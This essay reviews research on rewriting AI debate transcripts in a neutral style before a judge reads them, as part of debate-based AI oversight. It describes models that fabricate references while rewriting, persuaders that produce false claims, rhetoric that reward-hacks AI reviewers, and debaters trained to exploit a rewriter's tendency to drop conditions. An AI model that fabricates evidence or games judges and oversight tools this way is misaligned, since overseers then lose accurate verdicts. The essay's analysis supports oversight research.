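Llama merged sentences and replaced short words with longer ones, which made the texts harder to read. Average sentiment fell slightly, from 0.13 to 0.11 on a scale from −1 to 1. A language model rated the rewritten self-driving essays 91% higher for persuasiveness and 33% higher for coherence than the originals. For the student essays, the gains were 33% and 6%. Huber and Niklaus also compared 20 pairs of texts from each dataset without knowing which version was the rewrite. They preferred the rewrite 79%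 of the time, but agreed with each other on only about two-thirds of the texts.

The fall in the last four rows of the table looks alarming for a debate, because the judge has to weigh premises and their links to the conclusion, but part of it is probably a measurement artefact. A classifier counts premises by the sentence, so two premises merged into one sentence count once. The automatic parser Huber and Niklaus used to identify links labels only about 58% of them correctly. If a model turned "traffic will ease because the cars communicate" into "communication between cars will ease traffic", the parser might miss the causal link even though the text still states it.

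But shortening alone cannot explain the fall, because the student essays lost 60% of their causal links and only 5% of their length. Huber and Niklaus conclude that the models cut "fluff" and leave the meaning unchanged, but they based this partly on reading ten texts from each dataset and did not systematically test whether each reason was still there. The lost conditional links deserve a closer check because removing a condition can make a claim much stronger, as when "self-driving cars will be safe if regulators test them properly" becomes "self-driving cars will be safe".

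The results also show that a rewriter can shorten one side's text more than the other's while following the same instructions. Between the first and final drafts, students lengthened their essays on self-driving cars from an average of 3,128 characters to 4,075, partly in response to expert feedback. Llama's rewrites of these drafts averaged 2,348 and 2,551 characters, which reduced the gap from 947 characters to 203. In a debate, narrowing the gap would counter a judge's preference for length, but it would also cut more from a debater who had used the extra space for evidence.

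Some additions also depended on the original text. Llama invented further references for some texts that already cited sources, so a debater who cited real evidence could be given fabricated evidence as well. It also sometimes put poorly connected arguments into bullet points, a format that many AI judges favour. Telling the model to write neutrally and add nothing might prevent both, but Huber and Niklaus did not test this.

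### Edits that favour a conclusion

Narrower instructions do not necessarily stop a rewriter from changing the argument. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku the first drafts of the same essays on self-driving cars, along with the experts' feedback. In some prompts they told the models to revise the essays generally, and in others only to make minimal edits or correct the grammar.

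One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". When asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, which reverses the student's reason so that it now contradicts the conclusion. Haiku kept the conclusion that America is not ready, but removed "perhaps" and added that the country should wait until it can introduce the cars efficiently and reap their advantages.

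Abdulhai and colleagues embedded every draft and compared its position before and after revision. When students revised their own essays, the drafts moved short distances in many directions. Revisions by the models moved the drafts further and mostly in one direction, even with the minimal and grammar prompts. The researchers interpret this as a shift towards support for self-driving cars.

The measurement doesn't fully support that interpretation, because embeddings also respond to style, and all three models made the prose more impersonal, cutting pronouns by 40–60% in general revisions. The evidence that the essays' conclusions changed comes from reading examples rather than counting how many essays switched sides. Still, the reversed sentence shows that a current type of writing assistant can damage an argument during a task that should preserve its meaning.

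If a rewriter does lean towards self-driving cars, applying it to both sides strengthens the argument for the cars and weakens the argument against them, so the lean does not cancel out. We should expect this problem on topics where the model leans strongly, and much less on a question such as which of two proofs contains an error.

### The same edit with unequal effects

Hedging is a clearer example of an edit that looks even-handed but isn't. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) presented each claim from a set of scientific papers twice, once with a table or figure that supported it and once with an altered version that refuted it. A language model reworded the claims in several ways, and 11 other models judged each one ten times. Because the same claims appear with both kinds of evidence, differences in their original wording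 cannot explain the results.

Correcting the grammar had little effect. A request for a more cautious tone, which turned "46.6%" into "approximately 46.6%", made every model accept claims more often. Averaged over the 11 models, the share of runs in which a model accepted the claim rose by about 4 percentage points for claims the evidence supported and about 6 points for claims it refuted. Eight of the models had a larger increase for refuted claims. Some of this difference arises because the models already accepted most supported claims, leaving less room for an increase.

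A vaguer claim is easier to accept, so it makes sense that hedging helps wrong claims. The shift remained after Wu and colleagues excluded rewrites that put hedges before numbers or comparisons, though that rule will not catch every change in meaning. A debate rewriter that added "approximately" and "may" equally often on both sides could therefore help the debater who is wrong. This breaks the assumption that side effects do not interact with what the rewriter leaves alone, here whether the claim is true.

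The models' accuracy mostly held steady, because they were usually so close to certain that a shift of a few points did not change the verdict. One exception was Gemma 4 31B, which judged a claim correctly with both kinds of evidence 61.0% of the time before the cautious rewriting and 55.7% after it. Wu and colleagues expect larger effects in cases where models are less certain, which are the cases people propose debate for.

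*Improving Argument Effectiveness Across Ideologies using Instruction-tuned Large Language Models* (2024) reports that rewriting by language models naturally made arguments more effective for liberals, so judges with different politics might react differently to the same restatement.

### Telling the rewriter to change nothing else

Off-target changes persist partly because models treat some attributes as if they belonged together. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) asked models to change a text's reading difficulty, formality, length or variety of vocabulary by set amounts. When they asked for harder text without mentioning formality, Llama 3.3 70B also made the text more formal. It did better on requests to move difficulty and formality in the same direction than on requests to move them in opposite directions.

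Rewriting can have different side effects on each debater when one writes above the target reading level and the other below it. To bring both to that level, a rewriter has to make the first debater's dense prose easier and the second's simple prose harder. If formality rises and falls with difficulty, the first debater's prose also becomes more casual and the second's more formal.

To measure side effects, Chang and colleagues treated each change to a text as a movement in a space with one dimension per attribute. They divided the length of the part at right angles to the requested direction by the length of the whole movement. The result is 0 if the text changed only as requested and 1 if it changed only in other ways. Llama 3.3 70B did best, but its median was still 0.718, which corresponds to moving about 46 degrees off the requested direction.

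Telling the rewriter to change nothing else did not solve the problem, and neither did more detailed prompts. Generating many rewrites and keeping the best one helped, but each doubling of the number of attempts brought only a small gain. Choosing the best one also requires measuring every attribute that should stay fixed, which is easy for word count but hard for the force of an argument.

Training reduced either the error in the requested change or the off-target movement, but not both. Chang and colleagues trained the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on difficulty and formality alone, rewarding it for landing close to the requested values of both. The average error in the requested change fell from 0.986 to 0.294, on a scale where leaving the text alone scores 1. Off-target movement did not improve; it was 0.147 before training and 0.160 after. When they rewarded the model only for avoiding off-target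 movement, that movement fell to 0.025, but the error in the requested change rose to 1.463, which is worse than leaving the text alone.

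## What the results predict for debate transcripts

Even a rewriter with no side effects could improve verdicts only to the extent that presentation had been swaying judges. The improvement could be large if judges respond mostly to wording. But a faithful rewrite preserves the claims, so it will leave most of the persuasion in place if those are what judges mostly respond to.

### What wins debates and changes minds

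In *Winning on the Merits*, Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues (2017) tried to predict the winners of 118 Oxford-style debates run by Intelligence Squared U.S. Panels of experts argue for and against a motion, the audience votes before and after, and the side that gains more votes wins. A classifier that used only linguistic features, such as emotional words, hedges, questions and replies to opponents, picked the winner 66.1% of the time. A model that also estimated the strength of each side's topics was right 73.7% of the time.

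The difference is nine debates, but human ratings show the same pattern. Annotators who did not know the results rated 44.4% of the winners' topics as strong, compared with 30.1% of the losers'. When Wang and colleagues added measures of style in a narrow sense (formality, hedging, word meaning and connecting phrases) to basic word counts, the classifier got only two more debates right. Measures of how debaters answered each other, added later, improved the total by four.

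The model had no labels showing which topics were strong. It learned which kinds of language tend to accompany strong topics, then used that language to assess the topics in new debates. Speakers with strong topics used more words of sadness and disgust, and more formal and concrete words. Speakers with weak topics used more joyful words and more words of intense emotion. An argument that the death penalty kills innocent people is naturally sad, so a rewriter that cut the sad words would remove a clue to the argument's strength. Removing every trace of an attribute must reduce accuracy in this situation, although a judge who follows the argument itself should not need the clue. Speakers also won these debates by moving an audience, so the winning side was not necessarily right.

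Claims play a larger role in experiments on persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to change the minds of 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. They randomly assigned each conversation one of eight strategies. Telling the model to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Appeals tailored to the listener's moral values did worse than the plain instruction.

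The number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between experimental conditions, and 75% when the analysis covered only models that AI companies had finished training themselves. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change. Hackenburg and colleagues did not assign the number of claims at random, so something else about fact-heavy conversations may explain part of the association. A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), found that the number of claims also accounts for much of AI's advantage over expert human persuaders and predicts which human persuaders do better.

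When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than ten, but the share that was accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims seem to have been a by-product rather than what persuaded people, because telling a Llama model to fabricate information made more of its claims inaccurate without making it more persuasive. People apparently responded to the number of claims, whether or not they were true.

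A faithful neutral rewrite of one of those GPT-4o conversations would keep all 25 claims, including the nine or ten false ones. The effect may be smaller in a debate because of two safeguards that rewriting does not provide. An opponent could challenge some of the claims, and a word limit would cap their number.

AI judges may respond differently from people, and the evidence on them is mixed. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found that the amount of persuasive rhetoric in an explanation did not predict how badly it misled the models. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) found that AI reviewers of scientific papers did not reward strong rhetoric in general, but gave higher ratings when authors described the same evidence or novelty more confidently. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), AI advocates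 argued legal cases before AI judges. Giving an advocate the arguments from the original case gave it only a slight advantage over an otherwise identical advocate.

### When persuasive debaters help the judge

The argument for neutral rewriting is that persuasiveness hides the truth. The best-known evidence against this is *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024). Two models debated questions about science-fiction stories that they could read but the judge could not. Each had three turns of up to 150 words. A tool marked quotations as verified if they matched the story exactly, and judges were told to trust only those.

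| Judge | Question only | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive by generating several drafts of each argument and keeping the one another model rated most likely to convince the judge. The selection did not use the correct answers. As debaters became better at winning, AI judges became more accurate, because debaters arguing for the right answer improved more. When the judge heard from only one adviser, more persuasive advisers misled it more often.

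*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that judges were 4 percentage points more accurate with debaters trained to win than with the same models before that training. Training advisers to persuade brought no such gain. But judges did almost as well as with debaters when two advisers argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments. Either the debaters were not refuting each other well, or the judges were not benefiting from the refutations.

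These results do not show that persuasive style helps judges. Khan and colleagues read the debates in which human judges chose the wrong answer and found that the most common cause was a weak argument for the right answer, usually because the debater chose quotations badly. A more persuasive debater may simply choose better quotations, and a faithful rewrite would preserve that advantage. If some of the advantage comes from explaining the evidence clearly, a rewriter could remove that part. The rewriter would also have to leave quotations unchanged, because a paraphrased quotation no longer matches the source.

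The truth may have less of an advantage outside this setting. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that language models were equally persuasive for true and false claims when people were unsure of their initial view. Falsehoods were relatively less persuasive only with people who were already confident of the truth. Debate is meant for questions on which the judge is unsure, where the truth may have little natural advantage.

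In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), models debated moral dilemmas and other questions without agreed answers. They won more often when defending what they already believed. But a separate model that compared the arguments in pairs rated those that went against the debaters' beliefs as better, especially for clarity and relevance, so clear, relevant writing was not enough to win.

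In the 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, human judges improved from 41.3% to 57.6%. These experiments are a harder test of debate than the science-fiction stories because the debaters had no hidden text to quote. They used 100 pairs of true and false statements, written by the researchers, on ten scientific and technological subjects. Both debaters spoke at the same time, in three turns of up to 100 words. Across all the experiments, 507 people took part, and about half began with a mistaken general belief about the subject.

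The human gain is less secure than it looks because judges in the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing. If they had ignored the debate and guessed again, their accuracy would have risen by about 9 of the 16 points. Judges who heard from a single adviser started at 51.3% and ended at 48.8%. The best result for debate came from a confidence-weighted vote among several human judges, which rose from 45.8% to 65.3% accuracy.

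For AI judges, the starting belief often mattered more than the debate. Carro and colleagues told some judges to begin with a correct view of the subject and others with a mistaken one. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the correct view and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the mistaken one. Also with the mistaken view, GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The instructions may have made the judges play a role instead of weighing the arguments. If the effect is real, a neutral style would not remove it, because it comes from the judge.

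*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) attributes the benefit of debate to the critic's competing account of the answer, and warns that more text from one side can push the judge towards agreement. Rewriting both sides in a neutral style would keep the competing accounts, but people may judge better when the text is in another style. In *It Matters How You Say It* (2026), people checked facts with AI advice written in one of eight rhetorical patterns. Some adversarial patterns improved their accuracy by making them more suspicious, and the patterns they liked best were not the ones that helped most.

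### What happens when the judge reads a different style

No published experiment seems to have rewritten both sides of a debate neutrally and compared the judge's accuracy with and without the rewriting. The closest test, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), instead added rhetoric to one side of generated debates about who committed the crime in four detective stories. The 369 human judges each read one debate and named the culprit. On average, the added rhetoric shifted their choices by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

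Liu and colleagues used four kinds of manipulation, and a neutral rewriter could reliably undo only one of them.

| Manipulation | Shift towards that side | What neutral rewriting could do |
|---|---|---|
| Technical or legal jargon | 7.2 points | Replace it with plain words |
| Logical fallacies | 7.1 points | Little, because the faulty reasoning is part of the argument |
| Anchoring on information given earlier | 9.2 points | Little, unless it reorders the argument |
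| Greater length | 11.1 points | Cut padding, but keep the extra reason that this version included |

None of the four effects is statistically significant on its own. The interval for jargon runs from −3.9 to 17.8 points, so the study provides little evidence about how much changing the wording alone would achieve. The average is probably also too high for ordinary debates, because Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulated side and moved none the other way.

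Even if a rewriter removed the whole 8.6-point effect, judges might not become much more accurate. The rhetoric helped whichever side used it. If honest and dishonest debaters use it equally, removing it makes the judge more accurate when the dishonest debater used it and less accurate when the honest one did, and the two changes nearly cancel. Average accuracy improves much only if dishonest debaters rely more on rhetoric. That seems plausible, since they have less evidence to use, but Liu and colleagues assigned the rhetoric themselves, so their experiment doesn't show which debaters would choose it more often. The argument for rewriting is stronger during training, when a debater that gains 8.6 points from rhetoric will probably learn to use it.

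An attentive judge may also treat rhetoric as a warning sign, which rewriting would remove. About 30% of the judges correctly identified the manipulated side, and they chose it 48% of the time, while the other judges chose it 63% of the time. However, Liu and colleagues asked about bias only after the verdict, so some judges may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

Outside debates, several researchers have restyled text before a judge read it, mostly with AI judges. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) rewrote 72 student maths answers that an AI judge had badly misgraded, using a standard format and keeping the same logic, and had them marked again. The judge still badly misgraded 88.9% of them and gave exactly the right mark on just 2.8%. Because the test included only answers that the judge had misgraded, a second marking would probably have corrected a few without any rewriting.

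In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), AI judges looked for the step at which a recorded piece of work went wrong. Paraphrasing the reasoning at that step barely changed their accuracy, which went from 61.1% to 62.5% for GPT-4.1 and from 58.6% to 58.9% for Claude Sonnet 5. But the study paraphrased only one step in each record, a much smaller change than rewriting a whole debate.

Restyling has done more to reduce bias. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), a model rewrote both competing answers in the same style, which was attractive or humorous rather than neutral. A measure of Llama-3.1-8B's preference for its own answers fell from 18.7% to 7.2% with the attractive style, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 8.4% to 5.9% with the humorous one. A judge can become less biased this way without becoming much more accurate if most of its mistakes have another cause.

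An older experiment shows what might happen if a rewriter left out the arguments altogether. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), people answered questions using short extracts from a text, with or without arguments about them. When people had little incentive to skip a question, the extracts were about as useful alone, and adding the arguments lowered accuracy by a small amount that was not statistically significant.

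### One turn, rewritten three ways

Suppose a debate is about whether new streetlights reduced burglary in a town. The debater who says that they did gives this turn:

> **The numbers are devastating for my opponent.** Burglaries plunged 30% in the year after the new streetlights went up, probably because thieves hate being seen. My opponent clings to a feeble theory about police patrols, but the chief of police told the council that patrols did not change. *Every* street that got lights saw fewer burglaries. Yes, thefts from cars rose slightly, but nobody can seriously call that a failure. Unless burglary also fell on the unlit streets, the lights deserve the credit.

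Suppose also that burglaries rose on two of the streets that got lights, and that the year before the lights went up was the worst for burglary in a decade. The turn then contains a false claim and leaves out an important fact.

A rewriter that only swaps loaded words might produce this:

> The numbers count against my opponent. Burglaries fell 30% in the year after the new streetlights went up, probably because thieves dislike being seen, and every street that got lights saw fewer burglaries. My opponent's theory about police patrols is weak, because the chief of police told the council that patrols did not change. Thefts from cars rose slightly, but it is hard to call that a failure. The lights deserve the credit unless burglary also fell on the unlit streets.

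A full paraphrase goes further:

> Burglaries fell by 30% in the year after the town installed new streetlights. Burglars may avoid places where people can see them. The opponent attributes the fall to police patrols, but the chief of police told the council that patrols stayed the same. Burglaries fell on every street that received lights. Thefts from cars increased slightly, but this does not mean the lights failed. The lights explain the fall in burglaries.

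A list of claims with their evidence looks quite different:

> Conclusion: the streetlights reduced burglary.
> 1. Burglaries fell 30% in the year after the town installed the lights. Evidence: none given.
> 2. Police patrols did not change. Evidence: the chief of police's statement to the council.
> 3. Burglaries fell on every street that received lights. Evidence: none given.
> 4. Thefts from cars rose slightly. Evidence: none given.

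| Version | Cues the judge can still use | Reasons lost |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded words swapped | Bold and italic type, dismissive tone, confidence, order, choice of facts, false claim | None |
| Full paraphrase | Confidence of the conclusion, order, choice of facts, false claim | The condition about unlit streets; "probably because" becomes a weaker "may" |
| List of claims | Number and order of claims, choice of facts, false claim | Why lights might deter burglars; the condition; the reason patrols matter |

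These versions are invented, and a careful rewriter could avoid some of the losses, but they reflect documented patterns in rewriting. For instance, Huber and Niklaus found that conditional links almost disappeared when models rewrote arguments.

In the original, the debater agrees not to credit the lights if burglary also fell on the unlit streets. If the opponent shows that it did, the debater has lost by their own test. The paraphrase and the list omit this condition, so a judge who reads only one of them does not know that the debater proposed it.

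The list helps by showing that three of the four claims came without evidence, which a judge could easily miss in the original. But repeating "none given" also draws attention to the gaps, and a debater short of space may have left out evidence for a point that nobody disputes.

All three versions keep the false claim about every street and none mentions the unusually bad year. The opponent has to supply both corrections.

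### What to expect for each kind of cue

Nobody has tested these predictions on debates. They are inferences from results in other settings.

Formatting should be the easiest cue to remove, with the clearest benefit for AI judges. In *Judging the Judges*, four of five AI judges preferred the formatted version of identical content 73% to 97% of the time in a small sample. Two people shown the same pairs preferred it only 57% of the time on average, so removing formatting should affect human judges less. The rewriter needs an explicit instruction to use plain paragraphs, because the paraphrases Sun and colleagues studied often kept lists and bold type.

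Loaded words are also easy to replace, but replacing them will probably have little effect on human verdicts, because milder synonyms had no detectable effect in Feroz and Kunst's headline experiments. AI judges may respond more, since Mahbub and Feng changed some AI verdicts by replacing two words.

A full paraphrase should remove most insults, sarcasm and flattery while changing the argument little. Confidence is harder to handle. The experiment with AI reviewers suggests that making confidence uniform would stop debaters from benefiting when they describe weak evidence boldly. But Wu and colleagues found that a more cautious tone made AI judges accept claims more often, particularly false ones. A rewriter should therefore remove insults but keep each claim as strong as the debater made it.

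Paraphrasing a debate turn will mostly preserve its order and emphasis. Paraphrased answers kept their points in the original order in work by Sun and colleagues, as did paraphrased jailbreaks in work by Zeng and colleagues. A summary or list can change the emphasis, but it loses more content than a paraphrase does.

Rewriting also doesn't change who speaks first, and researchers disagree about which position helps. In their 2025 experiments, Carro and colleagues found that an AI judge favoured the second speaker when debaters took turns. Liu and colleagues found that human judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But each story had only one speaking order, so the two figures come from different pairs of stories, and the gap may partly reflect how hard those stories were.

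An AI judge's verdicts can depend on the order of the answers even when the judge has no consistent preference for either position. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that three small or fast models gave inconsistent verdicts on 25% to 76% of pairs when the answers changed places. *Judging the Judges* found almost no position bias, but it measured the average lean towards one position, which can be near zero even if many individual verdicts flip. Showing an AI judge the debate in both orders, as Khan and colleagues did, is a better remedy than rewriting, though it is harder when each turn replies to the one before.

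Feng and colleagues also found that judges became much less consistent when all the answers came from the same model and were closer in quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent judge they tested, gave inconsistent verdicts on 7% of pairs from models of differing ability and 25% of pairs from a single model. Two copies of one model debating through one rewriter would resemble the single-model pairs, so we should expect verdicts on close debates to remain unstable after rewriting. They may become less stable if the rewriter removes details that distinguish the two sides.

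A faithful rewrite should preserve a debater's selection of facts, which may become the most important remaining cue. This inference rests on the link Hackenburg and colleagues found between persuasion and the number of claims. Merging repeated claims would help against a debater who repeats a point to pad a case, but not against one who picks a misleading year for comparison. To correct that comparison, the rewriter would have to find the omitted year itself, and it would then be taking part in the debate.

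False claims should also survive neutral rewriting, since it doesn't check them, and some may become more believable. Feroz and Kunst warn that reframing can make readers more receptive to false content. Khan and colleagues' results suggest that verified quotations are a better defence. Without verification, the researchers note, a dishonest debater could invent a different version of the story that the judge couldn't check.

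### How debates differ from the texts researchers tested

Many of the rewriting experiments used single sentences, while even a short debate has dozens. The transcripts in the study by Khan and colleagues had up to 900 words, or about 40 sentences of ordinary length. If a rewriter changed the meaning of 2% of sentences, and the mistakes were independent, there would be a 55% chance of at least one mistake in a 900-word transcript. At the 15% rate that Yu and colleagues found for formality rewriting, we would expect six mistakes. Six is probably too high, because a debate sentence should be easier to rewrite than an isolated informal one, since the surrounding text shows what it refers to. But Intelligence Squared debates average 17,513 words and 255 turns, and at that length even a very careful rewriter would make some mistakes.

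A rewriting mistake in one turn can also change how the judge reads the next. Suppose the opponent in the streetlight debate replies, "By my opponent's own test, the lights failed, because burglary fell just as much on the unlit streets." If the rewriter dropped the test from the earlier turn, the judge won't find it there and may think the opponent is misrepresenting the debater.

One way to avoid this is to rewrite each turn before the opponent replies, so that both debaters respond to what the judge will read. Each debater could also check the rewrite of their own turn and point out what is missing. That would catch errors that an outside checker might overlook, since debaters have a strong incentive to notice when a rewrite weakens their case. But it would also give them a new way to influence the judge, because they could ask for stronger wording while claiming to correct an omission.

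The rewriter has to treat quotations differently from the text around them. A debater may repeat an opponent's exact words to expose a contradiction, and the contradiction can disappear if the rewriter words the two occurrences differently. The rewriter should therefore see the whole transcript and word the same claim the same way throughout.

Debate transcripts differ most from the tested texts in that debaters can be trained to win. Most of the tested texts were not written to defeat a rewriter, except in some of the jailbreak experiments. If bold type and sarcasm earn a debater no reward, training will favour other tactics that work. Hackenburg and colleagues saw a related shift when they used a reward model to choose the most persuasive of at least 12 replies from Llama models. The chosen replies contained more claims, but the share that were accurate fell by 2.2 percentage points. Those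 replies faced no opponent, however, and training debaters in self-play has made judges more accurate. Training with a rewriter may therefore push debaters towards better evidence if the opponent or a verification tool can expose false claims, and towards a larger number of dubious claims if neither can.

A trained debater could also exploit the rewriter's mistakes. If the rewriter tends to drop conditions, the debater can write "the lights cut burglary, unless burglary also fell on the unlit streets" and expect the judge to read only "the lights cut burglary". The debater has said nothing false, and anyone who checks the original will find the condition.
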